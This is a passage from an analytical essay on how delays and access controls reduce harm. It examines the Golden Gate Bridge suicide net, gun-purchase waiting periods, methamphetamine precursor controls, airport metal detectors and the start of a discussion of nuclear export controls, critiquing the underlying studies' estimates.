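| 2025 | 0.33 | 7.8 |

The suicide rate at the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024 was 73% below the rate before the net was installed (95% confidence interval 46% to 87%). The Swiss survey *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings* found a similar fall of 77% for safety nets. Four people died at the bridge in 2025, compared with an earlier average of 30 a year, and none died between June and December. Branch also reports one suicide early in 2026. The net does not stop every attempt. In November 2026 three surfers kept a man afloat until a Coast Guard boat reached him (Maxwell, 2026, *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge*).

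The net may not account for the whole fall. Suicides at the bridge peaked in 2013 and were already declining before installation began, while interventions had been rising. Shin and colleagues could not adjust for wider trends in suicide or for the pandemic. But a drop from 30 deaths a year to four, most of it around the time the net went up, is very hard to explain without the net.

The intervention figures are harder to interpret. The 94 interventions in 2025 were close to the average of about 99 a year from 2000 to mid-2018. Branch describes the 94 as about half the average before the net, which suggests that fewer people were coming to the bridge, but that comparison holds for the last years before the net, not the longer period. The ratio of interventions to deaths rose from about three to one before installation to more than 20 to one in 2025. Shin and colleagues think the net may give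 staff more opportunities to step in. If so, part of its value comes from delaying people long enough to be detected.

The unfinished net was much less effective. In 2023, 14 people died at the bridge, most of them where the net had not yet been installed, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *January 2024 Update on the Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Deterrent System* (2024). People apparently will look for another spot on the same bridge, even if few go to a different bridge.

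Other incomplete barriers have had mixed results. They can work, but they have to obstruct people. Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide*, studied four bridges where jumping was still possible after the changes. Suicides fell by 63% at one and 74% at another, but did not detectably fall at the other two, one of which had a strip of low spikes. Austin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention*, also found no benefit from such a strip at a Californian bridge, though the two studies probably overlap. Attempts there averaged 10.3 a year before the spikes and 11.8 after. The spikes cost $420,000 and were meant mainly as a psychological deterrent, so they would have delayed very few people for long.

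Nobody has yet tested for displacement from the Golden Gate to other sites or methods. Shin and colleagues had no data on suicides elsewhere or by other means, and they say such a test would need a register of every suicide in the city or state, with its place and method. Rodríguez (2026) reports in *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%* that a man who had survived a jump from the bridge told a local reporter that people would find other ways to die. The usual reply to this claim dates from almost fifty years ago.

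### What happened to the people stopped at the railing

Richard Seiden, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, traced 515 people who had been restrained from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. In *Where Are They Now?* (1978) he reported that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The other 32 had died violently, 25 of them by suicide.

The median person in the group Seiden followed was restrained in about 1963, and so had only about eight years of follow-up by 1971. People on both sides of the argument over the barrier have repeated that he followed the group for 26 years, which PsychiatryOnline gives as the average and a sceptical article on MDedge gives as the median. Neither can be right, because 26 years is the time from the bridge's opening in 1937 to the median case.

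The mistake makes a large difference to the suicide rate. Crediting all 515 people with a little over 26 years each gives 13,690 person-years, which includes many years before most of them had gone near the railing. Seiden's own table of cases gives a median follow-up of about 8 years and a total of about 4,950 person-years. The number of suicides stays the same, so the rate becomes

25 / 4,950 ≈ 505 per 100,000 a year

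instead of 183. With only 25 deaths, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 330 to 750. Even the lower figure is very high. The rate for the whole population of England and Wales in 1963 was about 12.

Seiden's main finding still holds because it does not depend on the length of follow-up. Of 515 people who had gone to the bridge to die, 490 had not died by suicide when the study ended. If everyone stopped at one site went on to die by suicide in another way, far more of the 515 would have died. In Conner and colleagues' survey, 36% of Americans from households with guns believed that everyone stopped from using a firearm would find another way.

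The correction shortens the period over which anyone can say this. If the rate of 505 had continued unchanged for 26 years, about 12% would have died by suicide. That is only a projection, but it is a better guide to the long run than the study's 5%, and it agrees with other evidence. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, which followed people for 37 years after self-poisoning, notes a common estimate that 10% to 15% of those who attempt suicide eventually die by it. It also found that suicides continued for almost four decades, so eight years is too short to call the remaining people safe.

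A more serious weakness is that Seiden's group may differ from the people a net stops. Some of the 515 might have stepped back without help, and those who died at the bridge before anyone could reach them may have been more determined. Suppose only half of the group would have jumped, and all the later suicides came from that half. The share who later died by suicide then doubles to about 10%, and the 26-year projection rises to 23%. In the blocking model, these are rough values for s·r, the share of the benefit lost to later deaths. Both are still well below the 0.42 and 0.48 calculated from the Sri Lankan and British figures by counting all the additional deaths as substitution.

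*Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier*, published before the net existed, used a similar allowance. It assumed that 12% to 13% of the people a barrier stopped would later die by suicide, and estimated that the barrier would save 286 lives over 20 years at about $180,000 each. The net actually cost $224 million, far more than those figures imply. If it saves 286 lives, that is about $780,000 a life before maintenance, or about a quarter of the $3.2 million that the study took as the US Department of Transportation's minimum value for a life saved.

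Ten of the 32 violent deaths (31%) came within six months of the person being stopped, a period that made up about 5% of the follow-up time. The yearly rate was roughly 3,900 violent deaths per 100,000 people in those six months and 470 afterwards. Even in the first six months, when the risk was highest, 98% of the group did not die violently.

Help that starts months later will miss many of the people who need it most. The person who talks someone back from the railing can take them straight to care, but someone who sees the net and goes home may never meet anyone who knows they were there. Getting them into care may not be enough. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* describes refusal of follow-up care as widespread among high-risk patients leaving hospital, and others quickly drop out. The remaining 22 violent deaths came after the first six months, so brief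 help would have ended too soon for most of those who died.

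## Waiting periods for buying guns

A waiting period makes a buyer wait between paying for a gun and taking it home. The buyer still gets the same gun, so almost anything the law prevents has to come from the delay. In January 2024, six US states and the District of Columbia had a waiting period for all gun buyers, and four more states had one for certain types of gun, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits lasted 3 to 14 days.

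### How long the danger lasts

Survivors of suicide attempts often say they acted very soon after deciding to. The review *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* includes one study in which 74% acted within four hours of deciding, and another in which more than half acted within 30 minutes of an argument. *The meaning of being suicidal* cites research in which suicidal thoughts began minutes before an attempt.

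These accounts come from survivors, and few people who attempt suicide with a gun survive, so the accounts mostly describe other kinds of attempt. Survivors' answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 29% of the people with suicidal thoughts who said they had never made a plan had still taken preparatory steps. And some attempts are not sudden. One student in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* described attempts that followed months of build-up.

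Even if the short intervals are accurate, they may have little to do with waiting periods. Someone who acts half an hour after an argument uses whatever is at hand rather than going out to buy a gun. A wait affects only people who set out to buy a gun, and they are probably more deliberate than the average survivor.

Purchase records give better evidence about those people. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) followed 26.3 million adults with no earlier record of buying a handgun, 676,425 of whom then acquired one. California makes buyers wait ten days. One new buyer died by gun suicide during the wait, nine died on the day they could collect the gun, and 102 died in the week after that. By the 30th day after purchase the total was about 168, or 14% of all gun suicides among the new owners during the 12-year study. Among all the new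 buyers, there were about 15 deaths a day in the week after collection day and four a day over the next 13 days.

Some people evidently buy a gun to die by suicide, and some of them still intend to after ten or even fifteen days. California buyers had to wait fifteen days in 1991, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported, yet their gun suicide rate in the first week after purchase was 57 times that of the state's population, according to UC Davis' *STUDY SHOWS SUICIDE IS THE LEADING CAUSE OF DEATH FOR GUN BUYERS* (1999).

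These records show only the cases where the wait failed. A buyer whose intention faded on the fourth day looks just like any other gun owner who did not die. Researchers have to estimate the number of such buyers by comparing places with and without the law.

### The effect on suicide

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses every change in state waiting-period law from 1970 to 2014. *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* (Rohan, 2018) describes a similar study by the economist Griffin Edwards and his colleagues. *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) and *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) use county-level data, which allow finer comparisons. A dash in this table means there is no estimate to report.

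| Study | Years | Gun suicides | All suicides | Gun homicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all law changes | 1970–2014 | −7% to −11% | −2% to −7% | −17% |
| Luca and colleagues, one federal law | 1990–1998 | −6% | −4% | −17% |
| Edwards, as reported by Rohan | 1990–2013 | −2% to −5% | – | no consistent effect |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | −5% | −2% | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | −12% | – | – |

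All the estimates for suicide point in the same direction, but those from Luca and colleagues depend heavily on the choice of model. Suicide trends may already have been different in states that adopted waits. When they gave each state its own straight-line trend and also controlled for economic and demographic changes, the fall in gun suicides shrank from 7% to about 1%, which could easily be chance. Suicides by other methods rose by about 5%. Taken literally, these results mean that waits prevented no suicides overall. But a separate trend for each state can also absorb part of a real effect, especially one that builds up gradually, so this isn't clearly the better model.

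Edwards and his colleagues found no matching rise in suicides by other methods. Arnold and Priestley found a 5% fall in gun suicides and a fall of about 2% in all suicides, which allows a rough check. Guns accounted for 53% of US suicides in 2020, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, so a 5% fall in gun suicides should lower the total by about 2.7% if nobody switches to another method. The smaller fall they found implies that s·r in the blocking model is about 0.25, although rounding alone would allow anything from zero to about 0.5.

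Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour waiting period for handguns in June 2015, as *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* recounts, and Hadah and colleagues cite a study that found higher suicide rates there afterwards. That fits the other results, but one state's suicide rate can rise for many reasons.

### Leakage across state borders

Arnold and Priestley found no statistically significant fall in suicides in counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period. Counties further away accounted for the whole reduction. One would expect this if people who face a wait at home can get a gun sooner across the border.

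The finding does not prove that waiting periods have no effect near a border, and county death rates don't show where anyone got a gun. Border counties may differ from the rest of a state in other ways, though Arnold and Priestley controlled for county demographics and other state gun laws, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that gun laws have effects outside the states that pass them. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) found fewer gun deaths in states whose neighbours required a permit for every gun purchase, but its main results do not include waiting periods.

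If the border explanation is right, a state's waiting period is more effective when neighbouring states have one too. ICPSR draws the same conclusion and suggests that a regional or national waiting period would work better. The border explanation would also mean that the average effect in these studies understates the effect on people who can't easily avoid the wait.

### Why the largest estimate is probably too high

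Hadah and colleagues have the longest data series and got similar overall results with several other statistical methods. They also report that each added day of waiting lowers gun suicides by another 0.74%, which would be direct evidence that the delay itself matters. But several of their other results suggest that the 12% includes the effect of something besides waiting periods.

Waiting periods for guns should have little effect on suicides by other methods, so those suicides are a useful check. After states adopted waiting periods, suicides by other methods barely changed overall, but they fell significantly among men, white people and people aged 55 and over. After states repealed waiting periods, suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, while gun suicides rose by 4.5%. Something other than gun access was probably increasing suicides in the states that repealed them. If it affected gun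 suicides equally, there is no sign that the repeals themselves increased gun suicides.

Hadah and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that states may have improved mental health services or passed other gun laws at the same time. They also suggest that someone who first tries to buy a gun may get through the crisis during the wait and not attempt suicide by any method. The second explanation could account for a modest fall in non-gun suicides, but it's hard to see how it would make them fall more sharply than gun suicides.

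The estimates for particular groups are also far too large. The estimated fall in gun suicides is 0.92 per 100,000 people overall but 14.4 per 100,000 among white people. Even if every death prevented was a white person's, both numbers could be right only if white people made up about 6% of the population. The estimated fall among people aged 55 and over is 25 per 100,000, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). In the analysis by length of wait, each added day prevents 5.63 gun suicides per 100,000 in that age group, so a five-day wait would prevent about 28 per 100,000, which is more than the group's starting rate of 24.99.

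Hadah and colleagues treat women as a comparison group because women use guns less often, and they count the lack of a fall among women as support for their result. But if delay protects new buyers, I would expect it to protect women too. In the California data, women who owned handguns had 35 times the gun suicide rate of women who did not, compared with about eight times for men. Gun suicide is rare enough among women that a real effect might not show up, but failing to find one is hardly evidence in favour of the law.

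The overall estimate has also changed considerably between versions. In an earlier draft, Compta and Hadah (2025) estimated a fall of 0.5 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant. The newer paper's figure of about 3,000 lives saved a year also needs care, because it is roughly the result of applying 0.92 per 100,000 to the whole US population, most of which lives in states without a waiting period.

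### Homicide

The evidence that waiting periods reduce homicide comes mainly from Luca and colleagues, who estimate that the waits lower gun homicides by 17% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 28%). Unlike their result for suicide, this one holds when they add state trends, although it shrinks to about 12%. Homicides without a gun did not change significantly, so the study passes the kind of check that Hadah and colleagues had trouble with.

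The Brady Act also provided something close to a natural experiment. From February 1994, this federal law required background checks on people buying handguns from dealers, and a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. An instant national check replaced the wait in November 1998. The law created new waits in 19 states that had not chosen to adopt one, so local trends in violence are less likely to explain the timing. Some other states already had instant checks and needed no wait, which helps separate the effect of waiting from that of the background check. Using only the years 1990 to 1998, Luca and colleagues again found a 17% fall.

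The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The simplest version of the Brady analysis, which does not adjust for background checks or anything else, shows a fall of about 10% that could be due to chance. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for changes in policing, drug use or lead exposure, which may have affected states differently. Edwards and colleagues, whose data cover the whole Brady period, found no consistent effect on homicide.

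The size of the effect is also a little hard to believe. A wait can prevent a killing only if the killer would otherwise have used a newly bought gun, or if the delay deters someone from buying a gun that would have been used later. For gun homicides to fall by 17%, at least 17% of them would have to depend on such purchases. Waiting periods may well have some effect on homicide, but the evidence for one this large is weak.

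### What the reviews conclude

Shank, Smolenski and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means*, considered only studies with a comparison group observed over the same period. They found 36, most of them about gun laws, and concluded that stricter laws were associated with a small reduction in suicide, if any. None was a high-quality randomised trial, so every estimate could also reflect other changes in the states that passed the laws.

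*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) modelled six types of gun policy together, including waiting periods, and found that the effects of individual policies were generally small and uncertain. Moving from the most permissive set of laws to the most restrictive was associated with a 20% fall in gun deaths (80% credible interval 10% to 28%). Several weak barriers may add up to a useful one, or a large combined effect may simply be easier to detect than to divide among the laws.

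The research organisation RAND (2026) published the fifth edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* in January 2026, drawing on 207 studies. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, gives its ratings for waiting periods:

| Outcome | Evidence that waits reduce it |
|---|---|
| Gun suicides | Moderate |
| All suicides | Limited |
| Gun homicides | Limited |
| All homicides | Moderate |

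The homicide ratings measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The rating for all homicides can therefore differ from the rating for gun homicides, even though a wait should lower all homicides only by lowering gun homicides.

A newer study found a larger difference, with gun suicide rates 13% lower in states with waiting periods between 1981 and 2024, according to Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*. The article also notes that the study's design does not allow causal conclusions. States with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns, and RAND finds that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. Researchers who compare states can therefore easily attribute the effect of low gun ownership to the law.

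Small effects are also hard to measure. RAND's *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* warns against models with low statistical power, which have a poor chance of detecting a real effect. When power is low, statistically significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. That is another reason to prefer the lower figures for gun suicide, about 2% to 5%.

### Why a wait that works moves the total so little

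A 5% fall overall could reflect a much larger fall among the people a waiting period affects, because most people who die by gun suicide have not just bought a gun. *Association between handgun purchase and mortality from firearm injury*, by Grassel, Wintemute and colleagues, examined deaths among Californians aged 21 and over in 1998. Of the 1,546 who died by gun suicide, 167 (11%) had bought a handgun within the past year and 220 (14%) within the past three years.

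Even among those 167, a wait of a few days can help only a fraction. In the larger study by Studdert and colleagues, the 168 deaths between the end of California's ten-day wait and the 30th day after purchase were 2.5% of the 6,691 gun suicides in the whole group. Without the wait, the 168 would have been higher, by an amount that depends on the share of people it stopped. If it stopped half, there would otherwise have been 336 deaths.

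| Share of these suicides the wait stops | Deaths without a wait | Deaths prevented | Fall in all gun suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 336 | 168 | 2.4% |
| Two-thirds | 504 | 336 | 4.8% |
| Four-fifths | 840 | 672 | 9.1% |

A wait that stops two-thirds of the people it affects would therefore lower gun suicides by about 5%, which is what Arnold and Priestley found. To lower them by 12%, the wait would have to stop about 84% of those people. The share needed is probably higher, because Studdert and colleagues left out people who already owned handguns. Including those owners would raise the total number of suicides, but a wait could prevent few of the added ones. Some of the 168 may also have had access to another gun.

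In the fading-intention model, stopping two-thirds of people in ten days implies that intention has a half-life of about six days. If the half-life were two days, only 3% of people would still be intent after ten days, so the 168 deaths would be the remainder of about 5,400 expected without the wait. California's wait would then have cut gun suicides by more than 40%, but no study of waiting periods finds an overall effect close to that. So people who buy a gun to die by suicide must either stay intent for longer than survivors' accounts suggest or include some who do not waver.

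If the half-life is about six days, a three-day wait would lower gun suicides by about 2%, a ten-day wait by 5% and a twenty-day wait by 6%. The first day alone would account for about 0.75%, close to the 0.74% a day that Hadah and colleagues estimate for the whole population. Their overall daily figure may therefore be about right for short waits, even though their figures for white people and older adults cannot be. It would be too high for long waits, because each further day adds less.

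Grassel and colleagues raise the possibility that a wait only delays suicides. Yearly death rates are some evidence against this. If the wait only delayed each death by ten days, the yearly total would dip slightly in the law's first year and then return to its old level. In the main model of Luca and colleagues, gun suicides were still about 7% lower four or more years after a state adopted a wait. That estimate has the weaknesses already described, but a lasting fall of any size means that some people survived for years.

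Gun buyers may still be at risk after a waiting period, because they usually take the gun home. In *The Association of Suicidal Ideation With Firearm Purchasing*, 53% of first-time owners who bought during a surge in gun sales reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 27% of buyers who already owned guns. Among California's new owners, 52% of gun suicides came more than a year after the purchase. Most of the people Seiden followed after they were stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge did not later die by suicide, but they had not gone home with a gun. Unlike a bridge barrier, which is still in place during a person's next crisis, a waiting period protects a first-time buyer only once.

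## Opponents who adapt: methamphetamine supply and airport metal detectors

Someone who tries to buy a gun during a crisis may no longer want to die by the time the wait ends. Drug producers keep wanting money, and terrorist groups may pursue a cause for decades. Both can also study a control and look for a way around it. Delay still prevents harm in these cases, but mostly while the opponents are adapting.

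### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government acted against two large suppliers of precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) uses California data to trace what happened next.

| Measure | Change | Time to return to about the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | from 90% to 20% | 18 months |
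| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | −35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | 18 months |

Price is a poor guide to how quickly the market recovered. If these prices are for a gram as sold, a buyer in the fifth month was paying the old price for a much weaker drug. Methamphetamine use among arrested people also fell, by 55%, but property and violent crime did not drop substantially.

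Users don't seem to have switched to other illegal drugs. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review of 26 studies, reports that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, though those for alcohol rose slightly. Figures published by Santa Cruz County (1998) also fit a sudden shortage. Emergency episodes involving methamphetamine rose in the first half of 1995 and fell in the second, when epidemiologists in several western cities were reporting a shortage. The total for the year was no higher than in 1994, so yearly figures alone would not have revealed the shock.

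It is less certain which government action caused the shortage. A federal law that tightened controls on the same chemicals took effect in August 1995. James Cunningham, who has led twelve studies of precursor controls, attributes a 48% fall in California's hospital admissions to that law, while Dobkin and Nicosia attribute a 50% fall to the action against the suppliers. These are almost certainly the same fall. Giommoni and colleagues list the two actions separately among the 14 interventions, out of 37, that they rate as effective, which makes the record look slightly better than it is.

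### What a temporary shortage is worth

One could call the 1995 action a failure, because the market had recovered within two years, or a success, because it halved hospital admissions. To put a value on it, one needs both the size of the drop and how long it lasted. The benefit is the area between two curves, the harm that would have happened and the harm that did:

harm averted = ∫ [E(t) − A(t)] dt

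Here E(t) is the expected harm per month without the shock, A(t) is the actual harm, and the integral runs from the start of the shock until the curves meet again. Suppose that expected harm is constant, and that actual harm drops at once by a share d and then recovers in a straight line over T months. The area is then a triangle:

harm averted = d·T/2 months' worth of normal harm

For hospital admissions, d is 0.5 and T is 18, so the shock averted 4.5 months' worth of admissions. If hospitals would normally have had 1,000 such admissions a month, the shock prevented about 4,500. The same calculation gives 3.2 months' worth for treatment admissions, although a drop in those is a benefit only if fewer people needed treatment.

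The result depends a good deal on the shape of the recovery:

| Path of hospital admissions after the 50% drop | Months' worth averted |
|---|---|
| No recovery until month 18, then a full return | 9.0 |
| Steady recovery over 18 months | 4.5 |
| Fast recovery at first, with half the remaining gap closing every 4 months | 2.8 |

All three paths start with the same drop and are back to about normal by month 18. A study that reports only those two facts therefore leaves the benefit uncertain by a factor of about three.

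The expected curve is harder to estimate because nobody observes it. Dobkin and Nicosia describe a market with growing use, and the Santa Cruz County figures show methamphetamine emergencies rising by 261% between 1991 and 1994. If admissions would otherwise have grown each month by 1% of their starting level, a steady recovery would mean 6.1 months' worth of admissions averted by month 18, instead of 4.5. Admissions would by then be back at their old level, but still 18 percentage points below where they would otherwise have been.

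If growth then resumed at its earlier pace, admissions would stay 18 months behind schedule. This net delay would avert another 2.2 months' worth of admissions every year until growth stopped. But growth may have been about to stop anyway, in which case the flat curve and the lower figure are right. Any rebound above the expected curve, or any added harm from other drugs, would have to be subtracted from the total.

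Even a short drug shortage can prevent many deaths. In the United States, deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by over a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) examine whether a shortage could explain much of this fall. They think a change in the availability of precursors is the likely cause, according to Maryland Today's *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*. A fall of a third is about 25,000 fewer deaths a year, so if a shortage caused only half of it, that would still be more than 12,000 fewer deaths for each year the lower rate lasted.

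Other explanations would lower the expected curve. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the harm reduction movement and the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. If so, deaths would have fallen even without a shortage, and the area attributable to the shortage is smaller.

### A control that lasted longer and one that users hardly noticed

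In March 2007, Mexican authorities acted against a pharmaceutical company they suspected of illegally importing precursors, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and stayed lower into 2008. In US surveys, the number of people who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45%. Giommoni and colleagues report that this number had only partly recovered by 2013 and was still below the expected level when the data ended in 2014.

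Even if use had climbed back in a straight line by 2014, the total shortfall would equal about 19 months of normal use, roughly four times the figure for hospital admissions in 1995. The effect probably lasted longer because Mexico kept tightening its rules. It limited legal imports of the main precursor in late 2005, restricted distribution in early 2006, required prescriptions from September 2007, and banned the chemical for nearly all uses in 2008. A producer who lost one supplier in 2007 therefore had fewer legal sources to divert from.

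The seven-year figure needs some caution, because projecting the expected curve that far ahead is mostly guesswork. Giommoni and colleagues say elsewhere in their review that effects on methamphetamine typically last two years at most. So many rules arrived close together that it is also hard to isolate the effect of the closure. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, points out that Cunningham's team dated the start of Mexico's controls to November 2005 in two studies and to January 2005 in a third, where the earlier date happened to match a sudden change in the data.

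American limits on retail sales had almost the opposite result. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that small producers used as a source of precursors. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that adopted the laws at different times. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But they found no change in the results of workplace and hospital drug tests, and no rise in the quality-adjusted price. Users could evidently get methamphetamine from outside their state, and imports from Mexico were increasing at the time.

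Another study in the review, by Freylejer and Orr, did find higher prices, by 30% to 35% near the Mexican border and 40% to 55% far from it. The laws had more than doubled the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States, so prices would have risen much further if imports had not replaced most of the lost supply. They estimate that imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the effect on price.

The laws still did some good, because the laboratories are dangerous and pollute their surroundings. But an agency that judged the laws by laboratory seizures would have reported a large success, even though consumption stayed about the same.

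A control can also change who the opponents are. The Czech Republic tightened its rules on precursor chemicals in 2009, when small producers dominated the methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no fall in arrests or non-fatal intoxications, but a growing role for organised crime. Small producers may give up when a chemical becomes hard to buy, while larger groups can import it from a neighbouring country. The producers who remain are then better at getting round the next control.

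### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijackings

From February 1972 US airlines had to screen every passenger, but they could use a behavioural profile instead of a metal detector, according to the National Academies. Metal detectors followed in January 1973. William Landes found in a 1978 study that hijackings of American planes became far less common, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler then asked what the would-be hijackers did instead.

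*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the level of each type of attack shifted when a policy began, after accounting for recent numbers of that type and the others. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings increased.

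On this account, when one type of attack becomes harder, terrorists move their people and money into similar ones. Sandler, Enders and Cauley had already found in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990) that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking.

How much of the gain these other attacks offset depends on what one counts. Suppose metal detectors prevent ten hijackings of planes carrying 100 people each, and terrorists carry out ten kidnappings of one person each instead. The number of attacks stays the same, but the number of hostages falls from 1,000 to 10. If one of the hijackings would have ended in a death and five of the kidnappings do, deaths rise from one to five. In the blocking model, s is 1 for all three measures, while r is 1 for attacks, 0.01 for hostages and 5 for deaths. So a rise in other attacks shows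 that terrorists adapted, but not that the metal detectors failed.

Metal detectors also may not have caused all of these changes. In February 1973, a month after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back, and quarterly data cannot easily separate the effects of the two measures. Sandler and colleagues found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism, but a deal with the country that many hijackers wanted to reach is rather different from a UN convention. Political kidnapping may also have been spreading in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to screening, just as suicide by other methods was already rising in some countries when they changed their gas supply.

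Many hijackers of that period were not terrorists. Someone who wanted a free flight to Cuba had no reason to kidnap an ambassador instead. So s was probably lower for hijackers as a whole than for the transnational groups that Enders and Sandler studied.

Later assessments support the fall in hijackings more firmly than the rise in other attacks. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that they "may" displace attacks to other kinds of terrorism. It also reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) rated metal detectors the most successful of four policies, ahead of embassy security, tougher US laws and the 1986 strike on Libya. But the same small group of economists produced all three studies, using data from heavily overlapping years,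 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

### What decides how fast opponents recover

Profit helps the methamphetamine supply recover faster. When the price tripled in 1995, so did the reward for anyone who could still supply the drug, and a more effective control would have raised the reward further. Terrorists don't respond to a market price, and metal detectors stay in place between attacks. That may be why terrorists moved to other kinds of attack instead of waiting for hijacking to become easy again.

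The number of suppliers matters at least as much. Dobkin and colleagues explain that making these precursors takes a large industrial plant, so few companies produce them and the loss of one or two distributors can cause a shortage. In a passage Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia credit the success of 1995 to this concentration. They doubted that the same approach would work as well for cocaine and heroin, whose sources are more scattered.

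Giommoni and colleagues found the reverse for heroin and cocaine. Effects lasted two to five years for heroin and, after a 2006 rule, at least seven for cocaine. They suggest that producers of those drugs have fewer substitute chemicals and can't easily relocate. But the timing of the cocaine result is suspicious. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, as Giommoni notes, yet prices in the United States appeared to react at once. Colombia also changed its drug strategy in 2006, and cocaine seizures there rose by 60% over the next three years.

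When alternatives are easy to find, they can offset a control before it causes any shortage, as Mexican imports largely did with the state laws. Alternatives are also becoming easier to find. Most of the controls in the review date from 2010 or earlier, and suppliers have since developed chemicals specifically to fall outside the rules.

Governments can make up for a fast recovery by imposing new controls more often. Suppose each new control cuts harm to half its normal level, and harm then climbs back steadily over 18 months. A government that imposes one such control every 18 months keeps harm 25% below normal on average. If it imposes one every six months, the average reduction is 42%, because harm never climbs more than a third of the way back to normal.

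California came closest to this in the 1990s. Methamphetamine hospital admissions there fell 35%, 48% and 53% after federal laws took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997. But each law left some form of the precursors unregulated, and producers switched to it, so the next law had to cover what they were using. Federal rules in 1996, 2001 and 2006 had no measurable benefit. The 2001 and 2006 rules mainly restricted retail sales, and the large Mexican producers taking over the market did not buy their ingredients in American pharmacies.

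## Nuclear export controls and sabotage

Methamphetamine producers took about 18 months to recover from the shortage of 1995. A government that wants nuclear weapons can spend far more and keep trying for decades. But it needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and producing this material is the most difficult step in building a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008).

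A state can get fissile material in two ways. It can make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Or it can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to around 90%. Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that each separate the isotopes only slightly, so a plant needs a great many.

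In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members sell reactors and other nuclear equipment only to buyers who accept inspections, and they limit sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Since 1992 they have also restricted exports of dual-use goods, such as special alloys and precision machine tools, which have many non-nuclear uses. These controls leak, partly because smugglers learn new ways around them. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that policymakers react to new procurement methods instead of anticipating them.

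### Breakout time and timely detection

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon once it decided to. For uranium it is roughly

breakout time = W / C

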